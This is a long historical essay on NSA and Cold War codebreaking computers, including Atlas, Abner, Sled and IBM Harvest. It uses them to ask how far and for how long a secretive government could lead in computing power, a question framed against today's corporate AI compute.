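# Cold War codebreaking computers as a precedent for secret state leads in computing power

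## Why codebreaking needs computing power, and what counts as a lead

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US government agency responsible for signals intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Much of its work depends on cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes and ciphers without the key. From the late 1940s to the 1990s, the NSA and its predecessors bought, commissioned and built some of the most powerful computers in existence for this purpose, mostly out of public view. The historian Colin Burke (2002), in *It Wasn't All Magic*, judged the agency arguably the largest single user of advanced computers in the world.

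Companies now own the largest known computing systems, which they build mainly for artificial intelligence (AI). Could a government once again secretly rival or exceed their computing power? The Cold War codebreaking machines are the obvious precedent. How much they can tell us depends on how far ahead they were and for how long, how well the agency hid them, and what it gained from them.

The NSA grew out of two military offices. According to the NSA's short official history of its origins, the Navy set up a codebreaking desk in 1924 in OP-20-G, a section of its communications office. The Army's Signal Intelligence Service, under the cryptologist William Friedman, took over the Army's codebreaking when an earlier bureau closed in 1929. Both offices were tiny, and for most of the early 1930s the Army's consisted of Friedman and three young mathematics teachers, according to *The Code War*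 in Invention & Technology. Both grew during the war, and by 1945 the two services had installed 750 punched-card machines, according to Samuel Snyder's *History of NSA General-Purpose Electronic Digital Computers* (1964). Snyder had joined the Army's codebreakers in the 1930s and stayed on to work on their computers.

In 1949 the Secretary of Defense put most of this work under an Armed Forces Security Agency. The agency could act only when a council of the services agreed unanimously, and during the Korean War the intelligence it produced was worse than in the Second World War. President Truman replaced it with the NSA in the autumn of 1952.

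### Counting matching letters

Burke, who read through hundreds of boxes of NSA's records, describes codebreaking as a long search for patterns in huge amounts of raw data, which is duller than the popular picture of a few brilliant people having a flash of insight. One standard test, whose mathematics is in NSA's *The Index of Coincidence* (1955), shows where the labor comes from. The Navy first issued the pamphlet in 1929, and NSA still classified it as Confidential a quarter of a century later.

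When two English texts are written one above the other, the same letter appears in both at a given place about 1.7 times as often as it would with random letters. About 13% of letters in English telegrams are E, so the chance that both letters at a given place are E is 0.13 × 0.13, or 1.69%. For T it is 0.85%, and the total for all 26 letters is 6.69%. If every letter were equally common, the total would be 26 × (1/26)², which is 1/26, or 3.85%.

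A good cipher machine changes its substitution with every letter, so a single intercepted message looks almost random. But if two messages use the same stretch of key, the secret setting that fixes the substitutions, an analyst can line them up so that the key starts at the same place in both. The same substitution then applies to both messages at each position, so their cipher letters match exactly where their original letters did. They match about 6.7% of the time, the same rate as two ordinary English texts. If the messages are misaligned or use different keys, the rate drops to about 3.8%. An analyst can therefore tell that two messages share a key before decrypting either.

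Codebreakers often break a system by finding such pairs. The Soviet Union enciphered its most sensitive wartime cables with one-time pads, pages of random key that make messages unbreakable if each page is used only once. *Venona* (Hatch, 2022) describes how Army analysts found that the Soviets had used some pages twice. The Soviets had distributed the duplicates in a way that none of their own users could notice.

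The pamphlet's worked example comes from an American fleet exercise in 1925. The Navy's codebreakers had 13 messages in an unknown cipher and lined up each one with every other, 78 pairs in all. In one pair, the letters matched in 12 of 140 places. Chance would give an average of 5.4 matches, and a shared key about 9.4. Another pair matched in 14 of 220 places, compared with an average of 8.5 by chance. Both pairs proved to share a key, and the codebreakers eventually solved the messages.

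Samples this small can mislead. Random letters will produce 12 or more matches in 140 places about once in 120 tries, so among 78 pairs of that length there is nearly an even chance of at least one false alarm as strong as the real find. The analyst needs supporting evidence, such as the three-letter group that the first pair shared, or more text, which requires more counting.

The fleet messages were also an easy case, because the analyst could line up each pair from the first letter. Usually the shared stretch of key begins somewhere in the middle, so the analyst has to slide one message past the other and count again at every offset. Two messages of *L* letters overlap at 2*L* − 1 offsets, and the full slide compares every letter of one with every letter of the other once, making *L*² comparisons. A collection of *n* messages contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For messages of 140 letters,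 the totals are as follows.

| Messages | Pairs | Letter comparisons | Time at one comparison a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 78 | 1.5 million | 18 days |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 9.8 billion | 310 years |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 980 billion | 31,000 years |

Codebreakers compared each message with every other, so ten times the traffic meant about a hundred times the work. The number of overlaps they could find grew at the same rate, which is why they wanted all of the traffic in the machine and not just a sample. In one common wartime system, clerks disguised code numbers by adding further numbers from a book of 30,000. *The Code War* puts the odds that two 15-word messages would overlap by even one of these added numbers at about one in a thousand. At those odds, 13 messages will probably yield no overlaps, a thousand should yield about 500 overlapping pairs, and ten thousand should yield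 about 50,000.

The NSA had plenty of intercepted traffic for its computers to process. In the mid-1950s, listening posts around the world were sending 37 tons of intercepts a month to headquarters, according to a history of the agency's computers by Kent Sieg of its Center for Cryptologic History.

### Streams of characters and long numbers

Each step in this test is a simple check of whether two letters are the same. A letter fits into five binary digits, and the test requires no multiplication. The machine must read two long streams of characters from memory, compare them, keep a count, shift one stream along and start again. Its speed depends largely on how fast the memory can deliver characters.

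Weapons work calls for a different computer design, one that puts fast arithmetic first. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to produce artillery tables. To calculate a shell's flight, or later what happens inside a nuclear explosion, a computer multiplies and adds numbers with many digits over and over, using each result in the next step.

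When the Army's codebreakers compared computer designs in 1948, Snyder reports, they chose partly on the conviction that most of their work would be "relatively simple operations on many data items". They turned down the Univac, which soon became a famous commercial machine, because it calculated in decimal and many of their processes were binary. Their programmers then complained that standard designs were inefficient at comparing two streams of characters, so the engineers gave Abner, the Army's first computer, a special instruction nicknamed "Swish". This single instruction more or less carried out the sliding test. It ran two streams of five-bit characters through a comparing unit, counted the groups that matched, stored the count, and put one stream back in memory shifted by up to eight characters.

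The contrast is only partial, because the agency also ran statistics and pure mathematics, and it paid for supercomputers (the fastest general-purpose machines of their day) that suited physicists just as well. Burke points out that many other institutions did that too. The NSA differed because part of its work required machines that no other customer needed, and Burke came to think that the way to understand its computers was to ask what industry "could not or would not do for NSA". Manufacturers had little reason to design a machine that they could sell only once, so if the agency wanted one, it had to pay for the whole development or build the machine itself.

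Not all of that capacity went into breaking ciphers. In the first decades of the Cold War, the main Soviet systems were far harder to break than the German ones had been. Burke writes that the agency had to get its information from unencrypted messages, voice traffic and traffic analysis, the study of who is sending to whom, when and how much. This also took enormous data processing. The NSA's large stock of computers is therefore poor evidence by itself that the agency was reading Soviet ciphers.

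### What a lead is, and what can be hidden

People who call the NSA "ahead" of the commercial world can mean different things. Here, a lead means an advantage over everyone else in computing capacity, or compute, however one counts it. It can take three forms.

The agency may own a machine that nobody else has or can buy. Most of these were special-purpose devices, built for one task and much faster at it than a general-purpose computer of the same date. Just after the war, the services built several that each worked against only one foreign cipher system. Such a device may be years ahead of anything else on its own problem, but it is useless for any other. Even an expensive one can become worthless overnight if the enemy slightly changes its cipher, a risk the Navy's wartime engineers understood, as Burke recounts in *An Introduction to a Historic Computer Document*.

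Earlier delivery is a weaker advantage, in which the agency gets a machine before others get it too. The size of the lead is the time between the agency's delivery and everyone else's. In the 1950s the agency paid the Philco Corporation to build Solo, a computer that used transistors instead of vacuum tubes, and Philco then sold the design commercially as the Transac S-1000.

The agency may also lead by owning more computers than anyone else, even if anyone with the money could order the same machines. That lead lasts until somebody else spends more. Sieg counts more than 100 computers at the NSA by 1968, on five acres of floor, and calls them the largest collection of advanced computers in the country and probably the world.

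Secrecy also has to be defined carefully, because an outsider may not know that a machine exists, how large the whole installation is, or what it is used for. In the Second World War, the Navy kept the existence of its codebreaking machines secret. Some 4,000 people passed every day through the fence around its codebreaking compound in Washington, and only a handful of them were permitted to know that the machines were there. The government treated the existence of the NSA in much the same way for the agency's first years. Truman created it by a secret order, and the official manual of government organizations left it out until 1957, as Today in Civil Liberties History notes in *Secret Truman Order Creates National Security Agency*. After that, an attentive outsider could know that the agency existed and guess that it had computers, but have no idea whether it had ten or a hundred.

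The agency has kept the uses of its computers secret for longer than anything else about them. In 1946 James Pendergrass, a young mathematician with the Navy's codebreakers, wrote a report arguing that they should have a general-purpose computer, and showed step by step how one could run their tests, such as counting matching letters. The report led to a computer called Atlas. Its manufacturer soon sold a nearly identical model on the open market as the ERA 1101, but the report stayed Top Secret for decades. When Burke wrote about it, the agency had released only one part, with passages blacked out.

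### The declassified record

Nearly everything publicly known about these machines comes from histories that the agency commissioned, checked or wrote, so it may reflect the agency's own view.

Snyder's account is the closest to the events and the most exact on dates, parts and prices. Snyder was a former codebreaker writing about projects that he and close colleagues had worked on. Burke says the agency declassified the account partly because it made good publicity. Snyder could not explain why the agency wanted each machine, and he had to leave out its dozens of special-purpose devices because anything beyond their cover names would have revealed methods and targets.

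Burke was a university professor with no stake in the agency's reputation, and he gives the failed machines as much room as the successful ones. But in exchange for access, he had to promise not to publish anything without approval from the agency's censors. The material on the postwar decades was too thin for a full history, so the book stops in the early 1960s. Such facts also come out slowly. The preface is dated December 1994, but the agency released the book to the public only in May 2013, after a freedom of information request.

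Sieg's in-house history is useful because it runs into the 1990s and beyond, but it is the least reliable of the three. A deletion cuts off a sentence listing the kinds of signal that computers helped to collect. Sieg also makes mistakes, such as giving Abner a memory of 16,000 words. Snyder, who was there, gives 1,024; the larger figure fits Atlas, and Sieg has probably confused the two. Sieg concludes that the NSA's computers were generally well ahead of data processing equipment anywhere else, "almost always" so. But a retired senior NSA officer, whose letter appears in the foreword to Burke's book, recalled that the codebreakers drove the computer industry in the early days, kept pace with it in the 1960s, began to lose ground in the 1970s and struggled to keep up in the 1980s. The same office published both opinions. Since both come from insiders, a better check is to compare each machine's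 delivery date with the date on which others could buy its equal, which is often possible for the general-purpose computers.

The released histories mostly omit which systems a given machine broke, how often, and what the intelligence was worth, because the NSA cannot describe a success against a cipher without warning the people who use it. The agency has released least about its special-purpose devices, where its advantage was probably greatest. The record also covers only machines that the agency eventually chose, or agreed, to talk about, and careful reading cannot remove that bias. If the NSA had a computer in 1970 that it has never acknowledged, these histories would look the same.

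## Atlas and Abner: the first codebreaking computers, 1946–1955

The American codebreakers came out of the Second World War with two kinds of machinery. One kind was general-purpose punched-card machines, which operators used to sort, merge, count and print by carrying decks of cards from one machine to the next. The number of these machines fell from 750 in 1945 to about 300 by 1946. The other kind was fast devices wired for a single job. The best known was the Bombe, a cabinet of spinning wheels that searched for the settings of the German Enigma cipher machine. Each Bombe cost the Navy about $45,000 and took 20 minutes to run a standard problem. Germany's surrender ended that work. The Navy scrapped all but twenty or thirty of its Bombes, and the Army took apart its own Enigma machine, Madame X, which had cost a million dollars.

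### One machine for each target

After the war both services went on building devices for single targets, because nothing else was fast enough. Burke describes a family of these devices. One of them, Hecate, reached Washington in 1948 and attacked a foreign cipher machine whose name the agency still deletes from his text. The analyst guessed ten or twelve letters of the original message, and Hecate tried the cipher machine's possible settings, 100,000 a second, to find those that could turn the guess into the intercepted letters. A message of about 500 letters took some twenty minutes. No printer could keep up, so an operator copied each result from dials. Short guesses also produced many false answers, which people had to check by hand.

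Warlock, the Navy's next attempt, worked without a guess by deciphering 75 or more letters at every setting and scoring the result by how common each letter was in the target language. It printed only the results that looked like real text. Warlock took four years to build and cost more than $500,000. It was so large that it stayed at the factory in Minnesota, which became a remote branch of the codebreaking center.

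Hecate and Warlock were both put to use. On 1 March 1948 the Navy began Hiawatha, an electronic successor to the Bombe that might have needed 40,000 vacuum tubes and cost a million dollars. But its target, a Soviet cipher machine that the Americans called Longfellow, went off the air the following month.

Losses like this made engineers in both services want a single machine that could carry out every attack. In 1945 they planned a set of electronic boxes, each wired for one codebreaking operation such as counting matches or recognizing plain text, which an operator could connect in any order through a plugboard. This was not yet a computer in the modern sense. The boxes could all work at once, whereas a single-processor computer has to work one small step at a time. The Navy's version, Goldberg, arrived in late 1949, more than a year late. The Army wanted IBM to build its version, Sled,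 but the company had little interest in government work after the war and did not take on the project until the summer of 1948. The first two Sleds arrived in 1953.

Burke gives Sled's top speed as 30 million comparisons a second. Matching a thousand 140-letter messages against one another would take one person 310 years. If each of Sled's comparisons was between two letters, it could have done the job in under six minutes, not counting the time to load the messages.

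### Pendergrass's report

The codebreakers got the idea of a programmable computer from outside. In the summer of 1946, the Moore School of Electrical Engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, where engineers had just finished ENIAC, held a course on its successors. The mathematician John von Neumann and the ENIAC engineers had worked out a design that kept a computer's instructions in the same memory as its data, so it could be given a new job by loading a new program instead of rewiring it. The Navy's codebreakers decided to send Pendergrass only weeks before the course began.

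He came back convinced that a general-purpose computer could do most or all of the Navy's codebreaking, and he set out to prove it on problems his colleagues knew. His report included programs with estimated running times. He estimated that one would solve the Enigma problem in seven minutes, while the Bombe took twenty minutes plus setup time.

This was a weak argument on price. Burke points out that the computer was expected to be about three times as fast as a Bombe at perhaps ten times the cost, and the Bureau of Ships, which handled the codebreakers' purchases, was very reluctant to pay. The finished computer cost as much as 21 Bombes, which together could have run about seven Enigma problems in the time the computer was supposed to need for one. The case for the computer rested on later ciphers, for which the Navy would need only a new program.

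Joseph Wenger, the head of the Navy's codebreakers, won the argument with the Bureau, and he already had a builder for the machine. When the war ended, NCR, which had built the Bombes, wanted to return to making cash registers, and the Navy could not match civilian salaries for its wartime engineers. Wenger had therefore helped the engineers start a company. The Navy offered it contracts but no capital, according to Boslaugh's *The Navy Codebreakers and Their Digital Computers*. The money came from John Parker, a businessman whose factory in St. Paul, Minnesota, had made wooden gliders for the war and was about to run out of orders. By mid-1946 the firm, Engineering Research Associates (ERA), had hired forty of the codebreakers' former technical staff. Twenty Navy officers and technicians moved into the building to supervise them. ERA could take outside work, but Burke calls it the Navy's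 "captive corporation". One of the young engineers who later worked on its computers was Seymour Cray, who became the best-known designer of supercomputers.

### Atlas

ERA began designing Atlas in 1947 and delivered it to Washington on 8 December 1950. The machine contained about 2,700 vacuum tubes and cost about $950,000, triple the early estimates. The Navy's supervisors, who had all served at sea, insisted on a machine that ordinary technicians could repair. They had ERA build it in modules small enough to pass through a ship's watertight door, with smaller plug-in units that a technician could swap in minutes. The crew in Washington assembled the modules in eight days, and Atlas worked when they switched it on. Unplanned repairs took up only 16 of its first 500 hours.

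Atlas's weak point was its memory. Pendergrass had counted on the Selectron, a fast electronic storage tube, but its makers never got it to work reliably enough. ERA instead used a magnetic drum, a spinning cylinder that held 16,384 words of 24 bits each. The machine could read a word only as it passed under a fixed head. A full turn took 17,000 microseconds (millionths of a second), so a word at a random position took 8,500 microseconds on average to reach the head.

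Numbering the words in order around the drum lengthened the wait. While the computer carried out the instruction in word 1, word 2 passed the head, and the machine had to wait almost a full turn to read it. ERA's solution, "interlace", used a plugboard to renumber the positions so that word 2 lay a little farther around the drum and reached the head just as the computer was ready for it. In the best case, this cut the wait to 32 microseconds. A program that accessed memory 10,000 times would spend 85 seconds waiting with the average delay, and a third of a second with the shortest.

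To get this speed, programmers had to work out how long each step took and place every instruction and number accordingly. Snyder admits the effort was often excessive. This work ended only in 1956, when the agency added a small memory of magnetic cores, tiny rings that a computer can read in any order without waiting.

Even with perfect placement, Atlas could reach its drum only about 31,000 times a second, and comparing two letters took several such steps. It was therefore several thousand times slower at this task, the codebreakers' most basic, than Sled at its top speed. Atlas also had no magnetic tape, so data came in on punched paper tape, at first at 140 characters a second. The drum held about 65,000 letters at four to a word, less than half of a thousand 140-letter messages. Snyder writes that the agency could not use Atlas on problems with large volumes of data. Its strength was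 statistics and mathematics. NSA's *Before Super-Computers*, a short official history, reports a belief that Atlas's first working program attacked the Soviet cables of the Venona project, looking at cases where the same text had been sent under different keys.

Arnold Cohen, an ERA engineer, believed that Atlas was the first finished, working stored-program computer an American company had delivered to a customer. But others were close behind, and SEAC, which the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, had built for its own use, was already running. The codebreakers were borrowing it in the summer of 1950.

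### Borrowed time on SEAC

The agency's first successful computer program was written to protect American communications, not to break codes. Snyder recalls in *Earliest Applications of the Computer at NSA* that on 11 July 1950 the staff responsible for that protection asked him for several hundred number tables for a system that disguised Navy call signs. Each table was a four-by-four square of random numbers from 1 to 36 that had to pass a series of arithmetic tests, and each needed a matching table to reverse its effect. Clerks working by hand built a table one number at a time, calculating at each step which value to avoid. Snyder and a colleague, Red Lathroum, had the computer fill all sixteen places at random, test the result, and discard it if it failed.

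They learned to program SEAC from a single sheet on which Ida Rhodes, a Bureau analyst, had written all of its instructions in red pencil. The Bureau charged $24 an hour and let them in after midnight and on Sundays. Their first session was on 23 August. The memory failed repeatedly, and Lathroum noticed that some failures came when the building's air conditioner switched on. In one session of about 16 hours, the machine worked for perhaps four and a half. They still delivered almost 900 tables, and colleagues came in at midnight to see an electronic computer run.

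### Abner

The Army's codebreakers read Pendergrass's report in December 1946 and wanted a computer too, but they had no captive company to build one. Raytheon would not promise a machine in less than three years. The Moore School was busy building one for another branch of the Army. Reeves Instrument offered a good price and an early date, then left the computer business as the contract was taking shape. In August 1948 the Bureau of Standards agreed to design a computer for the Army to build. Within a year the Bureau had fallen behind because it was rushing to finish SEAC, and the Army's engineers, who had never built a computer, decided to go ahead by themselves. According to NSA, the order to start production came only with the Korean War, and the pressing need was again to protect American messages, because existing methods were too slow to check the encryption tables that the troops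 would use.

Abner's memory consisted of 128 glass tubes of mercury, each holding eight words, for a total of 1,024. A crystal at one end of each tube turned electrical pulses into sound waves, which took 384 microseconds to travel to the other end. A second crystal turned them back into electrical pulses, which the circuits had to keep sending around again to preserve the data.

Because the Army was designing its own machine, its programmers could ask for instructions that no manufacturer offered. The most ambitious was Swish, which performed the sliding comparison of two messages. On an ordinary computer, a programmer had to write separate steps to fetch a letter from each message, compare them, add one to the count if they matched, and move on to the next pair. Swish did all of this as one instruction, then wrote one of the messages back into memory, shifted for the next pass. The programmer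 set the size of the groups it compared, from 1 to 63 characters, so it could look for single letters or longer repeated passages.

Suppose the streams are XQRTAB and QRTXAB and the group size is one. Lined up from the start, they match in two of six places, the final A and B. After the second stream is shifted one place, its Q, R and T line up with the same letters in the first, and three of the five remaining pairs match. A program can search for a shared stretch of key by repeating the instruction with a shift of one each time and noting where the count jumps.

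Abner's builders finished it in September 1951 and got the last of its special instructions working in April 1952. It cost about $600,000. Programmers liked it, and on some of the agency's tasks it beat computers with faster circuits. It could also run magnetic tapes while it calculated, which few other computers could do. One of its special instructions, Swish, later became a model for several special-purpose devices and for part of Harvest, the large computer that IBM built for the agency.

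The same complexity made Abner very hard to keep running. Atlas was usually working more than 90% of the time. Snyder gives no such figure for Abner but says neither copy was highly reliable, "although they had a number of periods of good 'up-time'". Card readers, printers and tape drives broke down often, which sometimes made the results wrong. The second Abner, which an outside company delivered in 1955 for about $750,000, used quartz instead of mercury in its memory, which worked only within a narrower temperature range than the instruments of the day could hold. The machine needed so much repair that it had done little useful work by 1958.

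### Nomad

Neither Atlas nor Abner could handle the tons of intercepts arriving every month. Nomad, a planned computer built around a very large, fast magnetic-tape system, was supposed to handle them by sorting and rearranging traffic in bulk. In September 1951 the agency awarded the contract to Raytheon, which was not the lowest bidder, because it thought Raytheon understood the problem best.

Raytheon's engineers then kept reopening basic design questions, including the type of memory, the form of the instructions and the kind of circuit. A leading tape expert resigned in early 1953. The project manager failed to get full security clearance, so the agency could not easily explain why it wanted some of the features he was supposed to build. The contract covered Raytheon's costs plus a fixed fee, so the agency paid for the delays. It ended the contract in June 1954, after spending about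 $3.25 million, more than three times the price of Atlas. The machine would probably have been out of date by the time it was delivered.

Snyder writes that the agency was partly to blame because it had signed the contract before the design was ready, had not looked closely enough into what Raytheon could do, and had too few engineers to supervise the work.

The agency's next projects were more modest. Bogart was designed to clean up raw data before larger machines processed it. ERA's engineers delivered the first in 1957, and it ran so reliably that analysts wanted to use it for other work too. Solo, Philco's transistor computer, was a desk-sized copy of Atlas's successor. The agency had hoped to put forty in its analysts' offices, but it never ordered another after the first, which arrived in 1958, cost about $1 million and needed a year of repairs.

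### From the agency to the market, and back

The Navy let ERA sell a commercial version of Atlas on condition that the company never mention the original or its purpose. ERA announced this version, the 1101, in December 1951, a year after it had delivered Atlas. The name was a private reference to Atlas's Navy designation, Task 13, because 13 in binary is 1101. The announcement surprised the industry, which had not known that ERA was building a large computer. But ERA offered no programming manual and hardly any input or output equipment, and Boslaugh reports that nobody bought one. Atlas II, the successor that the agency installed in October 1953, had longer words and a small electronic memory in addition to its drum. Remington Rand, which had taken over ERA, had more success selling a nearly identical machine under the name 1103, the first in a long-lived commercial line.

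The codebreakers' lead in general-purpose computers was thus short. Commercial computers also narrowed it, and in May 1953 the codebreakers installed one, an IBM 701, alongside their own machines. Secrecy did little to preserve the lead because it covered who the customer was and how the machines were used, but left the design free to circulate. That secrecy held until 1977, when the public learned of the Atlas computers and their purpose.

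Snyder presents this history as one of leadership. In his account, the Navy's order established ERA as a business, and even the failed Nomad design contributed to the Datamatic 1000, which became part of Honeywell's range. He adds that IBM drew much of its early thinking about computers from the agency's experience with large data problems. The claim about ERA is easy to accept, since the Atlas and 1100 machines were nearly the same. So is a similar claim about ERA's magnetic drums, which IBM bought for the computers of the American air defense system. The claim about IBM's ideas rests mainly on Snyder's word. He writes that suggestions from the agency's staff improved the IBM 704, but does not say what they were.

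Burke asks why the codebreakers, who had such a need for computing, did not invent the computer themselves. In the 1930s the Navy commissioned an electronic comparing machine from Vannevar Bush of MIT, but gave the work too little money and support, and the machine he delivered in 1938 was unreliable. Burke thinks that a steady program might have put the Navy among the first to build a modern computer. Once the war began, each change in an enemy cipher was an emergency, and the engineers chose whatever would work soonest. The Army's gunnery experts, who paid for ENIAC, could let their engineers experiment. Secrecy then limited what the codebreakers could exchange with the people who had got ahead of them, and Pendergrass was under orders to listen when he went to Philadelphia.

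Emergencies and small budgets cannot fully explain why the Navy's codebreakers had not sought a programmable computer. By the end of 1945 the war was over, the Navy had promised them several million dollars for new machines, and they had listed what they wanted. Burke himself notes that the list did not include a programmable computer. Some of the best electronics engineers in the country still believed that a codebreaking operation had to be wired into the machine, and wired machines did remain faster for another decade or more. It took a university course to show them what a programmable computer could offer.

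## IBM Harvest and Project Lightning, 1955–1976

In the 1950s the NSA's most important target was the Soviet Union, whose best ciphers still resisted attack. A study under former president Herbert Hoover recommended an all-out program against them, similar in scope to the one that developed the atomic bomb. According to Sieg's NSA history, which reports the recommendation, these ciphers were the agency's highest priority by the late 1950s. The agency was already seeking money for the effort in 1956.

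Lieutenant General Ralph Canine, the NSA's first director, brought in Howard Engstrom to lead the research. Engstrom had worked on the Navy's Bombe and then headed ERA, the company that built Atlas. He asked the agency's scientists and codebreakers how strong the Soviet systems were and how much long-term research could speed up computers. Their answers led to Project Freehand, a plan to build a computer much faster than any existing one, and Project Lightning, which was to develop the parts for it.

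The large machine the agency actually got was IBM's Harvest, which went into service in 1962. The idea behind it was older than Freehand.

### A bargain refused

Devices built for a single target were fast, but the whole machine became useless if the target disappeared. Snyder writes that in April 1954 the agency considered a plan called Farmer to avoid this. A powerful general-purpose computer would handle storage, input, output and statistics for every problem. For each new target, engineers would build only the part specific to that attack and connect it to the computer. If the target then changed its cipher, only the attachment would become useless.

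A committee took up Farmer in June, the same month the agency canceled Nomad. A study group endorsed the idea in November, but little came of it until IBM approached the agency in May 1955.

IBM's Stretch research program aimed at a computer 100 to 200 times as powerful as the best of the time. The computer's transistor circuits would run at about 10 million cycles a second. A small memory would deliver a word in half a microsecond, and a larger one in two microseconds. While the machine carried out one instruction, it would fetch the next ones and their data, so that the fast circuits would not have to wait for memory. IBM had spent many millions on this research and could not afford to build a machine to test it. It offered to build the first one for the NSA at a fixed price of $3.5 million.

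That was only slightly more than the agency had just lost on Nomad. Its technical staff thought the offer was a great bargain but turned it down. Understandably cautious after Nomad, they doubted that the fast memory was ready. They also wanted a machine designed more closely around their own work.

The agency paid IBM for three 18-month studies instead. Silo cost $821,203 and supported the fast memory. Plantation, later renamed Rancho, cost $828,340 and produced the design of Harvest. Tractor, which began in January 1957 and cost $337,443, was for a very fast magnetic-tape system. IBM had been paying for the tape work from a limited research budget and had no plans to sell such a system, but the NSA probably needed one more than any other computer user. Together the studies cost almost $2 million, more than half of what IBM had asked for a complete computer.

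Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, accepted much the same offer that the NSA had refused. Its Stretch arrived in 1961 as the fastest general-purpose computer in the world, and Stretch machines remained the fastest until 1964. The NSA received Harvest early in 1962. It had given up its chance to have the first Stretch by holding out for a machine better suited to codebreaking.

### One design for three customers

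IBM now had three kinds of customer for one research program, and too few qualified people to design a separate machine for each. The Atomic Energy Commission, which owned Los Alamos, needed fast arithmetic. The NSA wanted to perform logical operations on two streams of data at once and to switch easily between types of problems. Businesses, to which IBM hoped to sell a later version, cared more about price and reliability than about top speed.

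A committee of IBM's senior designers, nicknamed "3-in-1", answered by dividing the computer into units. Every version would have the same central processor and connections to memory. The weapons laboratory would add a unit for fast arithmetic, and the NSA would add one for comparing and transforming streams of text. Shared circuits and components would make spare parts cheaper and easier to get.

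To save money, the designers soon let the NSA's streaming unit use some of the central processor's hardware, and they included the arithmetic unit in Harvest as well. Snyder concedes that this violated Farmer's basic principle, since the agency could not detach the streaming unit and connect a different one. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on February 27th* puts Harvest's own electronics at about twice the physical size of the Stretch computer to which IBM attached them, and they could not run without it.

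IBM submitted its design in May 1957 and signed the contract on 30 April 1958. Engstrom and Snyder, two of the people who knew most about the agency's computers, had opposed the project. According to Sieg's NSA history, they argued that Harvest's technology was not advanced enough and that paying for it would interfere with Freehand. Lieutenant General John Samford, Canine's successor, approved it anyway. Snyder did not mention his opposition in either of his published accounts of the machine.

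The technical part of the objection had some merit. The fast memory relied on special magnetic cores with three holes, and the main purpose of the Silo study was to prove them. In May 1960 IBM gave them up because they would not be ready in time, and used pairs of ordinary ring-shaped cores instead. It is harder to tell whether Harvest took money from Freehand. Neither Sieg nor Snyder describes a finished Freehand computer, but neither blames Harvest for that.

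### Two streams in, one stream out

Harvest could run as an ordinary computer, fetching and carrying out one instruction at a time on 64-bit words. For codebreaking it also had a streaming mode, which developed the idea behind Abner's Swish instruction. The programmer filled in 20 "setup words" that specified which data the machine would read, in what order, and what it would do with them. The streaming unit then processed the data one character at a time, without needing a new instruction for each.

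Two source units, P and Q, each fetched 64-bit words from a different part of memory and split them into characters of one to eight bits. Each stream of characters then passed a "match station", which detected characters the programmer had chosen, such as an error marker, and could replace them without slowing the stream.

The streams met in a logic unit, which could combine each pair of characters in 32 ways and pass the result on. It could also send a one-bit signal when some condition held, and a counter could add up the signals. In the sliding test for a shared key, P would supply one message and Q the other, and the counter would go up by one whenever the two letters matched.

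The counter also had a threshold. If the programmer set it at 12 matches for overlaps of 140 letters, random text would reach it about once in 120 tries, so the machine could pass over nearly all the wrong alignments and interrupt its routine only for the few worth examining.

The order in which Harvest read data could also follow a pattern. One pattern, "triangular" indexing, made each round of a repeated operation one step shorter than the round before. This suited jobs that compared every message with every other. With a thousand messages, the first is compared with 999 others, the second with the remaining 998, and so on down to one. Harvest's programmers could specify this pattern in the setup, while Abner's would have had to write instructions to keep track of it.

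Harvest's other main tool was table lookup, in which a character from the stream becomes part of a memory address. Say that a table starts at position 1,000 and the letters A to Z have the numbers 1 to 26. When a B arrives, the machine adds 2 to 1,000 and goes straight to position 1,002, instead of searching the table from the top. It could then do one of several things there:

- It could read out what the table held and send it to the result stream. If the table contained the solution to a cipher alphabet, this would decipher the text.
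- It could add one to a number stored at that position. After the word BANANA, position 1,001 would hold 3, position 1,002 would hold 1, and position 1,014, for N, would hold 2. This is a frequency count, one of the codebreakers' commonest jobs.
- It could store a single 1 to record that something had occurred at least once. A complete record of which five-digit code groups had appeared in a body of traffic needs 100,000 such bits, which would take up less than 2% of Harvest's large memory.

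A third unit, R, collected the output and wrote it back to memory as a single stream.

The streaming unit handled a character every 0.3 microseconds, or about 3.3 million a second. At one pair of letters per step, it would have taken about 49 minutes to match a thousand 140-letter messages against one another. The Sled, which the codebreakers had received nine years earlier, was wired specifically for this kind of work and could have done the same comparisons in under six minutes at its top speed.

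The Tractor tape system supplied Harvest with data fast enough to match its speed. Tractor kept 480 tape cartridges in storage units. When a program called for a cartridge, a mechanical handler found it, mounted it on one of six drives and threaded the tape without an operator. Snyder (1977), in *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry*, calls it the first completely automated tape library. Each drive could transfer 1,128,000 characters a second, about seven times the rate IBM had thought feasible in 1955. The library held around 44 billion characters, which a single drive would have needed almost 11 hours to read at full speed.

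### Seven million messages

The best-known figure for Harvest's actual work comes from a 1960s efficiency report. According to i360Gov, the machine took 3 hours and 50 minutes to scan more than seven million messages of about 500 characters each for any of 7,000 words or phrases that interested the agency. That is about 507 messages, or 254,000 characters, a second. An analyst who spent thirty seconds on each message would have needed 29 working years.

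Raw speed does not explain this result. The messages contained about 3.5 billion characters in all. If Harvest had tried each of the 7,000 words at every position in the text, it would have made at least 24.5 trillion comparisons, which would take at least 85 days at 3.3 million a second.

With table lookup, a program can test for all the words at once. The first letter of a word in the text selects an entry in a table, and that entry points to another table for the next letter. If the list contains MISSILE and MISSION, they share a path through M, I, S, S and I, and the next letter distinguishes them. The program can reject most words in the text after a letter or two, so the amount of work depends on the length of the text and hardly at all on the number of words on the list. One of Harvest's instructions, Sequential Table Lookup, was apparently meant for chains of this kind. The streaming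 unit had time for only about 13 steps per character of text during the job, so the program must have used a method like this.

The tapes did not slow the machine much either, since one drive at full speed could have read the whole text in about 52 minutes.

The seven million messages were decrypts from a single foreign cipher system, which the public accounts do not name, so the agency could already read that system. Harvest's task was to find the few messages worth a person's attention among too many for people to read. Harvest also helped with decryption. In 1965 the agency reported that Rye, a network that gave analysts remote access to its computers, let them decrypt in minutes many messages that would have taken hours or days by hand, and that Rye routinely deciphered large batches of messages in solved systems. Whether the main Soviet ciphers were ever among those systems is not public.

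### Fifty to two hundred times faster?

In a paper exercise four and a half years before Harvest arrived, the NSA estimated that the machine would be 50 to 200 times faster than the best commercial computer. Popular accounts often repeat this figure as the finding of an NSA evaluation. If it had been measured on the finished machine, it would be one of the largest leads on record for any computer.

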